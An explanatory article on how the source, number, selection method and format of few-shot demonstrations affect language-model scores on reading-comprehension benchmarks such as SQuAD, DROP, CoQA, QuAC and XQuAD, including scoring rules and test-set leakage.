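# Few-shot prompting in reading-comprehension tests of language models: how the choice and format of examples change the score

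## How a language model is given a reading-comprehension test

A reading-comprehension test measures how well a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, can answer questions about a passage. Each item has a passage, a question and at least one gold answer, an answer the dataset counts as correct. Test software puts the passage and question into a prompt (the text the model receives), collects what the model writes, compares it with the gold answers and averages the results over thousands of items. In a few-shot test, the prompt also includes some solved examples, called demonstrations. A 3-shot test uses three demonstrations, and a zero-shot test uses none.

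Whoever runs the test must choose the examples, the layout and the scoring rule, and these choices affect the score. How much freedom they have in choosing depends first on the kind of answer the test requires.

### The tests and their answers

The best-known test is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. In *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowdworkers write questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles. Every answer was a span, a continuous stretch of words in the paragraph, so a system could pick the most likely span without checking whether the text supported it. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 questions that the paragraph does not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the paragraph. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty that the paragraph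 mentions but does not name. The correct response is to abstain. About half of the test questions are like this, so a system that always abstains scores 48.9 out of 100, not far below a weak model that scores in the fifties.

CoQA and QuAC consist of conversations about a passage. In *CoQA* (Reddy, Chen and Manning, 2018), the questioner and answerer both see the text, and a question can be as short as "Who?". The answerer highlights a span and then edits it into a natural reply, so answers are free text that mostly stays close to the passage. In *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018), the questioner plays a student who wants to learn about the topic but can't see the text, and a teacher replies with spans from it or "no answer". This makes QuAC's questions more open-ended. Its answers average about 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 3 for SQuAD, and a fifth of its questions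 have no answer.

DROP tests counting, sorting and arithmetic over a passage. In one example, a painting sold for $16.3 million against an estimate of $12 million, and the question asks for the difference, 4,300,000, which isn't in the text. In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) let crowdworkers submit only questions that an existing question-answering system got wrong. Two thirds of the answers in the training data are numbers.

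In RACE and BoolQ, the possible answers are fixed in advance. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) contains questions from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 18, each with four options. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs yes/no questions that people typed into Google with Wikipedia paragraphs. A model that always answers "yes" would get 62% of the BoolQ questions right.

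*The NarrativeQA Reading Comprehension Challenge* (Kočiský, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) introduced NarrativeQA, a test with questions about whole books and film scripts. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and answers in their own words from plot summaries. The dataset has 1,567 stories, and most questions have two reference answers (*A Study of the Tasks and Models in Machine Reading Comprehension*, 2020). A correct reply may share almost no words with either answer.

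| Test | Form of the answer | Questions | Original scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | span, or "unanswerable" | about 151,000 | exact match, token F1 |
| CoQA | short free text | 127,000 | token F1 |
| QuAC | span, or "no answer" | about 98,000 | token F1 |
| DROP | number, date or span | 96,567 | exact match, token F1 with a rule for numbers |
| RACE | one of four options | 97,687 | accuracy |
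| BoolQ | yes or no | about 16,000 | accuracy |
| NarrativeQA | free text | 46,765 | BLEU, Meteor, ROUGE-L |

### The three splits

The makers of a dataset divide it into three parts, called splits. Developers may train on the training split, which holds most of the questions. They use the validation split (also called the development or dev split) to choose between versions of a system, and they keep the test split for the final measurement. DROP has 77,409 training, 9,536 validation and 9,622 test questions.

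Researchers usually split a dataset into training, validation and test sets by passage. Rajpurkar and colleagues put 80% of SQuAD's articles in the training set and 10% in each of the other two, and Dua and colleagues did the same with DROP's passages. If they had split the data by question, a system could have trained on a dozen questions about one football game and then been tested on another question about the same game. Validation and test questions also have extra gold answers, since two careful readers often mark slightly different words. For CoQA, Reddy and colleagues collected three more answers for each of these questions.

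In few-shot testing, the training split typically serves as a source of demonstrations, and nobody trains on it. The validation split often replaces the test split, whose answers may be private. The developers of GPT-3, the 2020 model described below, reported validation scores for most tests with private answers because the model was too large to run on the test servers. EvalScope's *DROP*, the documentation of a current testing package, lists the 9,536 validation questions as the ones the package scores. A published "DROP score" may therefore come from questions that the model's developers could already see.

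### A prompt and its parts

Here is a complete 2-shot prompt. The final question comes from DROP, with its passage shortened and reworded, and the two demonstrations are invented.

```
Read each passage and answer the question in as few words as you can.

Passage: The island ferry leaves at nine and takes forty minutes.
In winter there is no Sunday sailing.
Question: How long does the crossing take?
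Answer: forty minutes

###

Passage: Marta planted six pear trees in 1998. A storm in 2004
brought down two of them.
Question: How many of the pear trees survived the storm?
Answer: 4

###

Passage: Oakland led early, when quarterback JaMarcus Russell threw
a 20-yard touchdown pass to wide receiver Chaz Schilens. Houston's
Brown kicked a 40-yard field goal in the fourth quarter.
Question: Who scored the first touchdown of the game?
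Answer:
```

The opening line is the instruction. The ferry and pear-tree examples are the demonstrations, each with its own passage, question and answer. The row of hash marks is the delimiter, which separates the examples. The test passage and the question to be scored follow the last delimiter, and the prompt ends with the answer cue, the word "Answer:" with nothing after it. The model continues the text, so the natural next step is an answer in the style of the two above it.

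The prompt template is the wording that stays the same from item to item (instruction, labels, delimiter and cue). The software also needs a stop sequence, a string at which it ends the model's output. The hash marks would work here. Without a stop sequence, a model that only continues text may answer "Chaz Schilens" and then invent a fourth passage. Badly chosen stopping points have badly distorted DROP scores.

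Real prompts are longer. EvalScope's default prompts for DROP contain three demonstrations and average about 5,450 characters. They end with an instruction for the model to reason step by step and finish with a line that begins "Answer:". The model therefore has to write this cue itself, instead of being given it at the end of the prompt.

A conversational test also needs the earlier questions about the same passage and their answers (the question history). A question such as "What was he like in that episode?" makes no sense without them. HELM, a test suite described in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), uses a random question from a QuAC conversation and puts at least two earlier question-answer pairs before it. The history is part of the item under test, so it is not a demonstration. It still shows the model what an answer looks like, so a zero-shot test on QuAC or CoQA gives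 the model more guidance than one on DROP.

### Scoring the answer

Exact match is the strictest rule. The software normalizes the model's answer and the gold answers, then gives a score of 1 if the model's answer equals a gold answer and 0 otherwise. In Rajpurkar and colleagues' original version, normalizing means ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Suppose the model answers the touchdown question with "wide receiver Chaz Schilens" and the gold answer is "Chaz Schilens". A reader would accept the reply, but the exact-match score is 0 because the strings differ.

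Token F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the gold answer, recall is the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the model's, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The model wrote four words, two of which are in the gold answer, so precision is 2/4, or 0.5. The reply contains both words of the gold answer, so recall is 1. F1 is (2 × 0.5 × 1) / (0.5 + 1), or 0.67. If a question has several gold answers, the software scores the reply against each and keeps the highest score. This question has a second gold answer, "JaMarcus Russell", who threw the pass. The reply shares no words with it, so the score remains 0.67.

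People also lose points over wording. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one human answer to each SQuAD test question against the others, the human answers got 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most of the mismatches came from an inessential phrase that one person included and another left out. F1 reduces this problem by giving partial credit for shared words, but it ignores what the words mean. If the reference answer is "Chaz Schilens", the wrong reply "not Chaz Schilens" has a precision of 2/3 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.8, while a correct but wordier reply can score lower.

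Ordinary F1 can give partial credit to a wrong answer, most commonly when the number is wrong. If the gold answer is "44 yards" and the model writes "39 yards", the F1 is 0.5 because "yards" matches. For DROP, Dua and colleagues set F1 to 0 whenever the numbers do not match. For unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, abstaining scores 1 and anything else scores 0.

Likelihood scoring suits tests with a fixed list of options, such as RACE and BoolQ. The software appends each option to the prompt separately, reads the probability that the model assigns to it, and takes the most probable option as the model's choice. The model doesn't write an answer, so its wording can't affect the score.

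The probability of an option is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long options start at a disadvantage. One RACE question has "taboo" and "topics that can never be talked about" among its options. Suppose that each word is one token, and that the model gives "taboo" a probability of 0.1 and each of the seven words in the longer option 0.5. The longer option's total is 0.5 to the seventh power, about 0.008, so "taboo" wins. Per token, the longer option wins by 0.5 to 0.1, so the same probabilities give a different answer. For most of GPT-3's multiple-choice tests, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, compared options per token. For RACE, they divided each option's probability by its probability after a bare "Answer:" with no passage, because that scored better on the validation split. This removes the advantage of common phrases.

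Likelihood scoring gives the same result on every run, but the tester must be able to see the model's probabilities. Many companies that sell access to their models do not show these probabilities, as Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*. Testers of those models must instead extract an answer from text the model writes.

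None of these rules works well for NarrativeQA. Its original metrics, BLEU, Meteor and ROUGE-L, count overlapping words and word sequences, so a good paraphrase scores badly. The alternative is an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether two answers mean the same thing. Biderman and colleagues consider this circular because the best automatic tools for recognizing a paraphrase are the models being tested.

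### Why the prompt holds solved examples

Before 2020, developers usually prepared a pretrained model for one of these tests by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on the test's own training split, often tens of thousands of questions. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), the best systems passed the human score on SQuAD 1.1 in September 2018 and on SQuAD 2.0 in March 2019.

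Brown and colleagues at OpenAI changed the procedure with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that they tested on more than two dozen datasets without further training. Everything specific to the task had to fit into a prompt of up to 2,048 tokens, typically enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Testers still use their definitions of the few-shot, one-shot and zero-shot settings. They credit the idea to earlier work, which had reached only 55 F1 on CoQA. GPT-3 reached 85.0 with demonstrations, against 88.8 for people. On the high-school part of RACE it got 46.8%, while the best fine-tuned system had 90.0%. Demonstrations helped on most of the reading tests, and developers could now run one model on dozens of tests without training it for any of them. Few-shot testing became standard for the models that followed.

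The tests were made when fine-tuning was the standard method, and their makers had published data and scoring code but no prompts. As Biderman and colleagues describe, each group that wanted to run an old test on a new model therefore had to write its own prompts.

GPT-3 was a base model, meaning that its developers had trained it only to continue text. After a passage and a question, it might continue with a second question, a list of options or a paragraph of commentary, since all of these follow questions on the internet. Demonstrations show that an answer should come next and what form it should take, such as two words instead of a sentence. Because some of what they supply is information about format, a base model may fail a zero-shot test even though it understood the passage.

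An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow instructions and answer users, so it responds to a bare question by answering it. A line such as "answer in as few words as you can" does much of what demonstrations used to do. Testing practice changed slowly. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert recalls that his group still mixed zero-shot and few-shot tests when it trained the Tülu 3 models in the summer of 2024. He says that by early 2025 everyone was testing zero-shot, and that demonstrations are now very rare for instruction-tuned models. He may be generalizing from the newest tests, since EvalScope still puts three demonstrations into its DROP prompt by default.

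## Where the demonstrations come from: training, validation and test questions

The demonstrations in the previous section's sample prompt were invented. In a real test, the tester draws them from a set of solved examples called the demonstration pool. The pool is usually one of the dataset's own splits, because its examples already have a passage, a question and a gold answer in the right form.

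Many testers never take demonstrations from the questions they score. This is a good rule, but breaking it can distort the score by anywhere from nothing to a few points, depending on which test question ends up in which prompt. Choosing a prompt because it scored well on the test can distort the score more, even if every demonstration comes from the training split.

### Which split testers use

Brown and colleagues drew a new random set of demonstrations from the same test's training split for each question they scored. LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, and StoryCloze, which asks for the right ending to a short story, had no training split, so the demonstrations came from the development split and the scored questions from the test split. The original Winograd test, which asks what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, has only one set of questions, so both the demonstrations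 and the scored questions came from that set.

Where a test had separate development and test splits, Brown and colleagues also used the development questions to choose the number of demonstrations. They tried several numbers on those questions and used the best one on the test questions. Development questions therefore influenced the final score even when none of them appeared in a prompt.

Later developers mostly kept to the training split. For DROP, Meta gave the base versions of its 2024 model Llama 3.1 three random training examples for each validation question, according to *Llama 3 Evaluation Details*. The developers of OLMo 2, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, used five demonstrations for DROP and scored 1,000 of its 9,536 validation questions, as they report in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). They followed *OLMES* (2024), a testing standard in which a person reads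 the training split from the beginning, ten examples at a time, and picks the demonstrations by hand instead of at random.

A dataset with a single split leaves no such choice. XQuAD consists of 1,190 SQuAD questions on 240 paragraphs, professionally translated into other languages. Zhang, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Demonstrations on Multilingual In-Context Learning*, tested five language models on it and eight other datasets. For most of the datasets, they sampled demonstrations from the validation split and scored the test split. TyDiQA, another multilingual reading test, has no test split, so they sampled from its training split and scored its validation split. For XQuAD, they used the one split for both purposes and made sure a question never appeared among its own demonstrations.

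Many testers leave these decisions to their software. The LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source testing package, reads the settings for each test from a small file. According to its tutorial, *Your First Task*, the file can name a training, a validation and a test split. The harness scores models on the test split, or on the validation split if the file names no test split, and the training split supplies the demonstrations. A setting called `fewshot_split` lets the tester draw demonstrations from another split, and the tester can also write fixed examples into the file.

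lm-evaluation-harness uses no demonstrations by default, so a task file that names no pool for them works until someone requests them. For example, the tutorial's sample file for BoolQ names only the validation split, which it scores. The *Task Configuration Reference* lists `fewshot_split` as empty by default and gives no rule for a dataset that has only test questions. Anyone who wants demonstrations for such a dataset should set the pool explicitly. The harness can print prompts, which makes it easy to check whether a question appears in its own prompt.

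### What a test-set demonstration can give away

Taking demonstrations from the scored questions is a problem for an XQuAD score only if the prompts contain something that helps with the question being scored and that a training example would not have supplied. Whether they do depends on which test questions they contain.

The plainest leak is a question that appears in its own prompt. Say a tester picks five XQuAD questions, puts them at the top of every prompt, and forgets to take them out of the scored set. When one of the five comes up for scoring, its gold answer is already in the prompt and the model only has to copy it. A correct answer there shows nothing about reading. But this happens for 5 questions out of 1,190, so it can add at most 0.42 points to the score, and only if the model would have got all five wrong without help. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly would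 probably have got three or four of the five right anyway. In general, with $K$ leftover demonstrations, $N$ scored questions and a true accuracy of $p$, the expected gain is at most

$$\frac{K}{N}(1-p)$$

which for this model comes to 0.13 points. Random draws that fail to exclude the scored question have the same effect on average, because each question then has a 5 in 1,190 chance of landing in its own prompt.

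Demonstrations taken from the test set can inflate the score more when the test is small. To save money, Zhang and colleagues scored chat models on at most 200 questions per dataset. Leaving five fixed demonstrations in a set of 200 could raise the score by as much as 2.5 points, enough to change the order of two similar models. This is easy to avoid by leaving the five questions out of the score or, when demonstrations are drawn separately for each question, by excluding that question from the draw, as Zhang and colleagues did.

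In the other 1,185 prompts, the demonstrations are test questions, but none of them is the question being scored. Most of them concern other paragraphs, and for these the objection is weak. A gold answer about a different paragraph is of no direct use, and it does not carry over to later prompts, because a prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged and each new prompt starts without the previous one. Contamination is different because the test questions were in the text on which the developers trained the model, so the model may have memorized the answers. Brown and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some of them in.

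The answers in demonstrations can affect the score, though. Zhang and colleagues replaced the answers in four XQuAD demonstrations with random answers taken from other examples. Token F1 fell by 26.7 points for Llama 2 and 24.6 for XGLM, both base models. It fell less for the chat models, by 5.5 points for GPT-3.5 and 9.6 for GPT-4. When the researchers added instructions about the form of the output, GPT-4 scored 79.3 with correct answers in the demonstrations and 79.8 with random ones.

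Correct demonstrations help base models a lot, presumably in part by showing that the answer is a short span copied from the passage. Training examples show this as well as test examples do. Demonstrations from the test set could have a small advantage if the two splits differ in topic or difficulty, because they would then resemble the scored questions more closely. In SQuAD, articles were assigned to splits at random, so there is little reason to expect a difference.

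The remaining possibility is a demonstration about the same passage as the scored question. A training example can't do this in SQuAD or DROP, because their makers split the data by article or passage. In XQuAD it can happen. Each paragraph has about five questions, so each scored question has about four others on its own paragraph. With five random demonstrations from the remaining 1,189 questions, the chance that at least one is about the same paragraph is roughly

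$$5 \times \frac{4}{1189} \approx 1.7\%$$

or a little more if some paragraphs have many more questions than others, so about 2% of prompts.

A demonstration on the same passage as the scored question can show the model which sentence to look at, which an ordinary demonstration cannot do. In the football example from the previous section, the scored question asks who scored the first touchdown. A demonstration that asks who threw the first touchdown pass and gives "JaMarcus Russell" points to the relevant sentence. Other demonstrations on the passage, such as one about the field goal, would help less.

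Even so, the effect on an XQuAD score has to be small. If the shared paragraph turned every wrong answer into a right one, a model at 70% would gain about half a point. Zhang and colleagues also compared random demonstrations with the four examples closest in meaning to the scored question. In XQuAD, many of the closest examples are probably questions on the same paragraph, so if sharing a paragraph helped much, these examples should have beaten random ones by a wide margin. XGLM gained 1.8 F1 points, Llama 2 gained 1.3 and its chat version 1.0, while GPT-3.5 lost 0.3 and GPT-4 lost 0.8. On TyDiQA, where the pool was a separate training split, four of the five models gained more than they had on XQuAD. This evidence is indirect, since the closest examples may also come from other paragraphs, but it suggests that the leak is minor.

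### Choosing a prompt by its test score

Even when every demonstration comes from the training split, a tester can inflate the score by trying several prompts on the test questions and reporting the best result. Part of the gain is real, because some prompts do work better than others, but the winning prompt also happens to suit those particular questions.

The luck can be larger than any of the leaks above. Suppose a tester has twelve equally good prompts, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and runs them all on XQuAD's 1,190 questions. By chance alone, each measured score varies with a standard deviation of

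$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1190}} \approx 0.013$$

or 1.3 points. The highest of twelve independent scores is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the true value, so the tester would report a score about 2.2 points too high. On 200 questions the excess would be about 5.3 points. These are upper figures, because different prompts tend to get the same questions right and their scores rise and fall together.

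In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021), Perez, Kiela and Cho measured how much published few-shot results owed to this kind of selection. Their main experiment used LAMA, which tests whether a model can recall facts, such as Dante's birthplace. LAMA isn't a reading test, but the method applies to reading tests too. They ran nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on 41 types of fact, with about twelve candidate prompts for each type and five demonstrations for each model.

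Perez and colleagues then compared ways of choosing a prompt when the tester has only the five demonstrations. Earlier researchers had picked the prompt with the best accuracy on a large set of other labeled examples. One method Perez and colleagues tried was cross-validation, in which the tester hides one of the five and measures the probability the model gives to its answer when shown the other four. The tester repeats this for each example and picks the prompt with the best average. Prompts chosen this way scored 5 to 7 points below those chosen by accuracy on the large set, and closed only 20 to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best one.

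Individual choices were also unreliable. For the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. Having 40 labeled examples instead of five did not clearly help. A model with a prompt tuned on held-out examples often beat a larger model with an untuned prompt, so comparing models when only one has a tuned prompt can rank them in the wrong order.

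Some of the 5 to 7 points is probably luck of the kind described above. Perez and colleagues estimated each prompt's accuracy on 120 held-out examples and took the top scorer as the best prompt, so its score reflected both quality and luck. This doesn't undermine their conclusion, because anyone who selects a prompt by its test score reports the same combination.

A second experiment included reading tests, but it examined training settings instead of prompts. It used ADAPET, a method that fine-tunes a model on 32 labeled examples. ADAPET scored 80.9% on BoolQ with settings chosen on the validation questions. It scored 78.9% with settings chosen by cross-validation on the 32 examples, about the same as with an average setting. On MultiRC, another reading test, exact match fell from 46.8 to 41.9. The average over eight language tests fell from 77.2 to 73.0, which put ADAPET behind two older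 methods that it had seemed to beat.

Perez and colleagues call a result "tuned few-shot" if the tester used a large labeled set to choose the prompt, and they put GPT-3's results in this group. They reserve "true few-shot" for results where the tester used only the few examples. They recommend that researchers report every prompt they tried, count validation examples among the examples used, and use the test set only once, after all decisions are final.

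Most published reading-comprehension scores would fail that standard, but for many purposes this doesn't matter. The strict version describes a user who has only five labeled examples. A tester who wants to know how well a model reads usually has thousands of training questions, and tuning a prompt on those does no harm as long as the scored questions aren't used for tuning. For DROP and several other tests, however, the scored questions are the validation split. Tuning on validation data is normal and proper when a separate test split exists, but on these tests it means tuning on the test itself.

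The developers of OLMo 2 set some whole tests aside and used scores on others, including DROP, to guide their decisions while building the model. The tests they set aside included a set of English exam questions, the trivia test TriviaQA and the math test GSM8K, though they did use 200 GSM8K questions to guide some choices. Their DROP score may therefore be slightly inflated in a way that their TriviaQA score for the same models is not.

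### Question history as a hidden supply of demonstrations

In CoQA and QuAC prompts, testers normally fill the question history with gold answers, regardless of what the model answered. Each earlier question-answer pair is therefore a solved question about the same passage the model is being tested on.

For CoQA, the OLMo 2 developers decided that the earlier questions and answers in each conversation were enough to show the model the form of the output, so they added no other demonstrations. *Olmo 3* (2025) also lists CoQA with 0 shots, compared with 5 for SQuAD, and notes that CoQA's examples are already inside each item. At the tenth question of a conversation, a "0-shot" CoQA prompt contains nine solved questions, more than the 5-shot SQuAD prompt. The first question has no history, so its prompt contains no examples.

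GPT-3's results on CoQA fit the idea that conversation history provides much of the benefit of demonstrations. The model scored 81.5 F1 with no demonstrations, 84.0 with one and 85.0 with as many as fit in the prompt. Demonstrations added only 3.5 points, since the conversation already showed that short answers were wanted.

Meta describes its SQuAD 2.0 setting for Llama 3.1 as 1-shot, but each prompt contains one demonstration, the passage, all earlier questions on that passage with their gold answers, and finally the question to be scored. Meta includes the earlier questions even though each SQuAD question can be understood on its own. The model may write up to 32 tokens, and its answer is scored by exact match.

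For a passage with five questions, the first has no history, the second has one answered question before it, and so on up to four for the last. That is two on average. With the one demonstration, the prompt holds three answered questions on average. For a passage with $n$ questions the average is

$$1 + \frac{n-1}{2}$$

so a passage with ten questions gives 5.5. The "1-shot" label counts only the demonstration.

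Meta's SQuAD template causes the same shared-passage leak much more often. Random draws in XQuAD put a question on the same paragraph into about one prompt in sixty, while Meta's template does so in four prompts out of five when a passage has five questions. The earlier questions and answers may also help the model decide when to abstain, which is the hardest part of SQuAD 2.0. If the tempting wrong answer to an unanswerable question is already the gold answer to an earlier one, the model has a reason to doubt it. An earlier unanswerable question also shows the model how to abstain. The history could also hurt, for instance if several unanswerable questions in a row lead the model to abstain on one that it could have answered.

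Meta's description gives no SQuAD score without the history, so the size of the effect is unknown. Meta used the same setting for two harder versions of the test, Adversarial SQuAD and Dynabench SQuAD. An ordinary prompt with one demonstration does not reproduce the test Meta labels "SQuAD, 1-shot". The data released in Meta's *Llama 3.1 Evals* include the configurations behind the reported scores, so copying the prompt from there is safer than rebuilding it from the label.

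The history also ties together the scores of questions on the same passage, which matters for estimating the uncertainty of an average.

### When the model's own answers replace the gold ones

In actual use, a model sees its own earlier replies, including the wrong ones, rather than gold answers. In *Ditch the Gold Standard*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2021) tested how this affects scores on QuAC. They took four systems already fine-tuned for conversational questions and scored each one with gold answers in the history, then with its own answers.

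They also had people talk to the systems. The questioners, who could not see the passage (as in QuAC), asked 8 to 12 questions per conversation. Other annotators helped judge whether each answer was correct. This produced 1,446 conversations about 100 passages, with 15,059 questions. The first two columns below are F1 scores and the last is the percentage of answers that the human judges accepted, so only the order of the systems is comparable across all three.

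| System | Gold history (F1) | Own answers as history (F1) | Human judges (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 82.6 |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 81.0 |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 87.8 |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 87.9 |

Every system did worse with its own answers in the history than with gold answers, but the size of the drop varied widely. ExCorD, which was trained on questions rewritten to make sense without the conversation, lost 6.5 points. GraphFlow, which models the links between the questions, the history and the passage, lost 15.3. GraphFlow ranked above BERT, a simple baseline that sees only the previous two question-answer pairs, when the history contained gold answers. When each system's own answers were used instead, BERT scored 5 points higher than GraphFlow, and the human judges also put BERT first.

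The imperfect agreement with the human judges gives some support for using the system's own answers. The judges saw almost no difference between HAM and ExCorD, while the F1 gap between the two grew from 2.3 points to 4.0. The swap in ranking between BERT and GraphFlow also depends on the unanswerable questions. On answerable questions alone, GraphFlow beat BERT under both kinds of history and according to the judges. A history made of the model's own answers is more realistic, but the automatic score can still differ from human judgment.

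It also creates a problem, because the next question in the dataset was written to follow the gold answer. In one conversation, the first question asks for the band Frenzal Rhomb's first song. The gold answer is "Punch in the Face", and the next question is "How did it fare?" If the system doesn't answer the first question, "it" refers to nothing. Li and colleagues checked 100 conversations with ExCorD and found that 23% of the questions became invalid in this way. In 44% of these, a pronoun or description had lost its referent, in 39% the question no longer fitted the conversation, and in the other 17% the correct answer had changed.

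They used software to detect questions with lost referents and write the missing names back in. The scores barely changed, with ExCorD going from 61.2 to 61.9 and GraphFlow from 49.6 to 48.2. The software caught about 72% of these invalid questions, so lost referents probably explain little of the drop. More likely, the systems had been relying on the gold answers to show where in the passage the conversation had got to, and their own wrong answers pointed them to the wrong place.

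This may not apply equally to few-shot tests. The four systems had learned from thousands of conversations with gold history, so they may have come to depend on it. A language model that gets the conversation only in its prompt has had no such training, and its scores may fall less, or more. This would be easier to check with Meta's SQuAD prompt than with QuAC, because SQuAD questions make sense alone. A tester could keep the one demonstration, delete the history, and measure how many points the score drops.

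## Which demonstrations are used, how many, and in what order

A 3-shot prompt for DROP contains three of its 77,409 training questions. The evaluator has to choose which three to use, whether to use the same three for every scored question, and their order. On most tests these choices change the score by a few points, but in one case a bad set of examples lowered a model's score by more than 20 points.

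### Four ways to choose

With a fixed hand-picked set, a person reads part of the pool, chooses the examples and uses the same ones in every prompt, as the OLMES standard requires. The prompt is then identical for every question, model and laboratory, apart from the item under test. The person can also leave out mislabeled examples and cover the kinds of answer the test calls for, such as a number, a name and a date for DROP. But the score depends on that person's judgment, and a set tuned on one model puts the others at a disadvantage.

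With a fixed random set, the software draws the examples once and uses them throughout. The prompts are just as constant and nobody's taste enters into them, but an unlucky draw affects every question. In SQuAD 2.0, about a third of the training questions are unanswerable, so the chance that a random set of $K$ demonstrations includes none of them is

$$\left(\frac{2}{3}\right)^K$$

or 30% for three demonstrations and 13% for five. With such a set, the prompt never shows the model how to abstain, on a test where half of the questions call for it. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, the researchers guard against this on classification tests by drawing at random while making sure that the set covers the different classes.

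Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute. Its version of the DROP test by Dua and colleagues uses three randomly sampled demonstrations and a seed of 42 by default. The seed fixes the software's random choices, so a second run draws the same examples. The documentation does not specify whether the software draws the three examples once or again for each question. Inspect's own sample code for the math test GSM8K loads the demonstrations once, while building the test, and uses the same block of examples in every prompt. DROP probably works the same way, and a tester can check by printing two prompts and comparing them.

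Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* also lets the tester turn off sampling and use the first examples in the dataset. This is risky for reading tests, because if the dataset groups questions by passage, several demonstrations will be about the same passage.

Fixing the random seed makes the choice of examples repeatable, but the chosen examples may still be atypical. Everyone who runs DROP with the same software and seed 42 gets the same examples. If these happen to suit one family of models, repeating the run will not reveal this, so the tester has to change the seed.

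The third method is a new random draw for each question, which Brown and colleagues used for most of GPT-3's tests. (For MultiRC, a reading test, they kept one random set for all questions.) Only the pool and the number of demonstrations stay constant. Some questions get a helpful set and others a poor one, and over thousands of questions the luck averages out. Suppose a model's accuracy is $p$ on average and varies between sets with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. On $N$ questions, the variance of the measured score is roughly

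$$\sigma^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{N} \quad \text{with a fixed set,} \qquad \frac{p(1-p)}{N} \quad \text{with new draws.}$$

With an accuracy of 70%, a $\sigma$ of 2 points and DROP's 9,536 validation questions, the standard deviation of the score is 2.1 points if every question gets the same demonstrations and 0.5 points if each question gets a new draw. Adding questions shrinks only the term that contains $N$, so a larger test does not correct for a badly chosen fixed set.

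HELM acknowledges that the choice of examples affects the score but still uses a fixed set. It argues that someone with only five labeled examples has only one set to use, so a score averaged over thousands of sets doesn't reflect that person's situation. Drawing new examples for each question is better for measuring how well a model reads, while a fixed set is better for measuring how a particular prompt will perform.

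The fourth method is retrieval, in which software searches the pool for the examples most similar to each scored question. The search rule stays the same, but the prompt changes with each question. Similar examples give the model an advantage that random ones rarely do. If a DROP question asks for the longest field goal in a football game, the training split almost certainly contains the same question about other games, and the gold answers show whether the expected format is "44" or "44 yards". The score therefore depends on the search software as well as the model. It also depends on a pool of thousands of solved examples, far more than the term "few-shot" suggests.

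In practice the advantage has been small. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on XQuAD, described in the previous section, base models gained one or two points, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 lost slightly. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared seven ways of choosing eight demonstrations for math problems, including random choice, similarity, and a preference for examples with more reasoning steps. For recent models, almost every method did about as well as a prompt without demonstrations, or worse.

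### How far the score moves from one set to another

HELM ran every test three times, each time with a different random set of up to five demonstrations, and recorded the gap between the best and worst scores. For 24 of 28 models, the median gap across tests was below 3 points. One of the four exceptions was davinci, the original GPT-3.

Some tests were much less stable. On the open-book version of NaturalQuestions, which gives the model a Wikipedia passage and a question that someone typed into Google, the median gap was 17.3 points. The F1 scores for davinci with the three sets were 37.6, 61.1 and 63.6. A tester who had drawn only the lowest-scoring set would have badly underrated the model without knowing it.

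A more recent experiment isolates the choice of examples more cleanly. Anvari (2026, *From Pixels to Pairs*) tested how well small instruction-tuned models extract labeled fields, such as a sponsor's name or a lot number, from the text of scanned forms. This task is close to a reading test with span answers. The main measure, value F1, is token F1 averaged over all the fields in a form, with missed fields scored as 0.

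Anvari rated each training form for complexity, using features such as its length and number of fields, and had a program assemble 20 sets of three forms. Five sets contained only simple forms, five only complex ones, five only forms from the middle of the range, and five a mixture. No form appeared in two sets, and Anvari fixed all 20 sets before running any model. Anvari then tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B on the same 47 forms, using each set in turn as the demonstrations. Because every prompt had three demonstrations, the number of demonstrations could not explain any difference in scores.

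Simple forms made the worst demonstrations, with an average value F1 of 51.5 for Qwen and 55.3 for Llama. Forms from the middle of the range gave 57.9 and 58.3. But scores also varied widely across the five middle-range sets, from 53.7 to 61.8 for Qwen and from 55.3 to 63.2 for Llama. The two models' averages on these sets were less than half a point apart, so a tester who ran each model with a single set could easily have reported either one as clearly better.

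Anvari's 8-point gaps cannot be compared directly with HELM's 3 points, because the gap between best and worst grows with the number of draws. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.69 standard deviations for three draws, as in HELM, and 2.33 for five, as in Anvari. Anvari's results therefore imply a standard deviation of about 3.4 points between sets. HELM's imply at most about 1.8 points for a typical model and test, and about 10 for open-book NaturalQuestions. Some of Anvari's spread must also come from sets that happened to suit the 47 forms used, and that part would shrink on a larger test.

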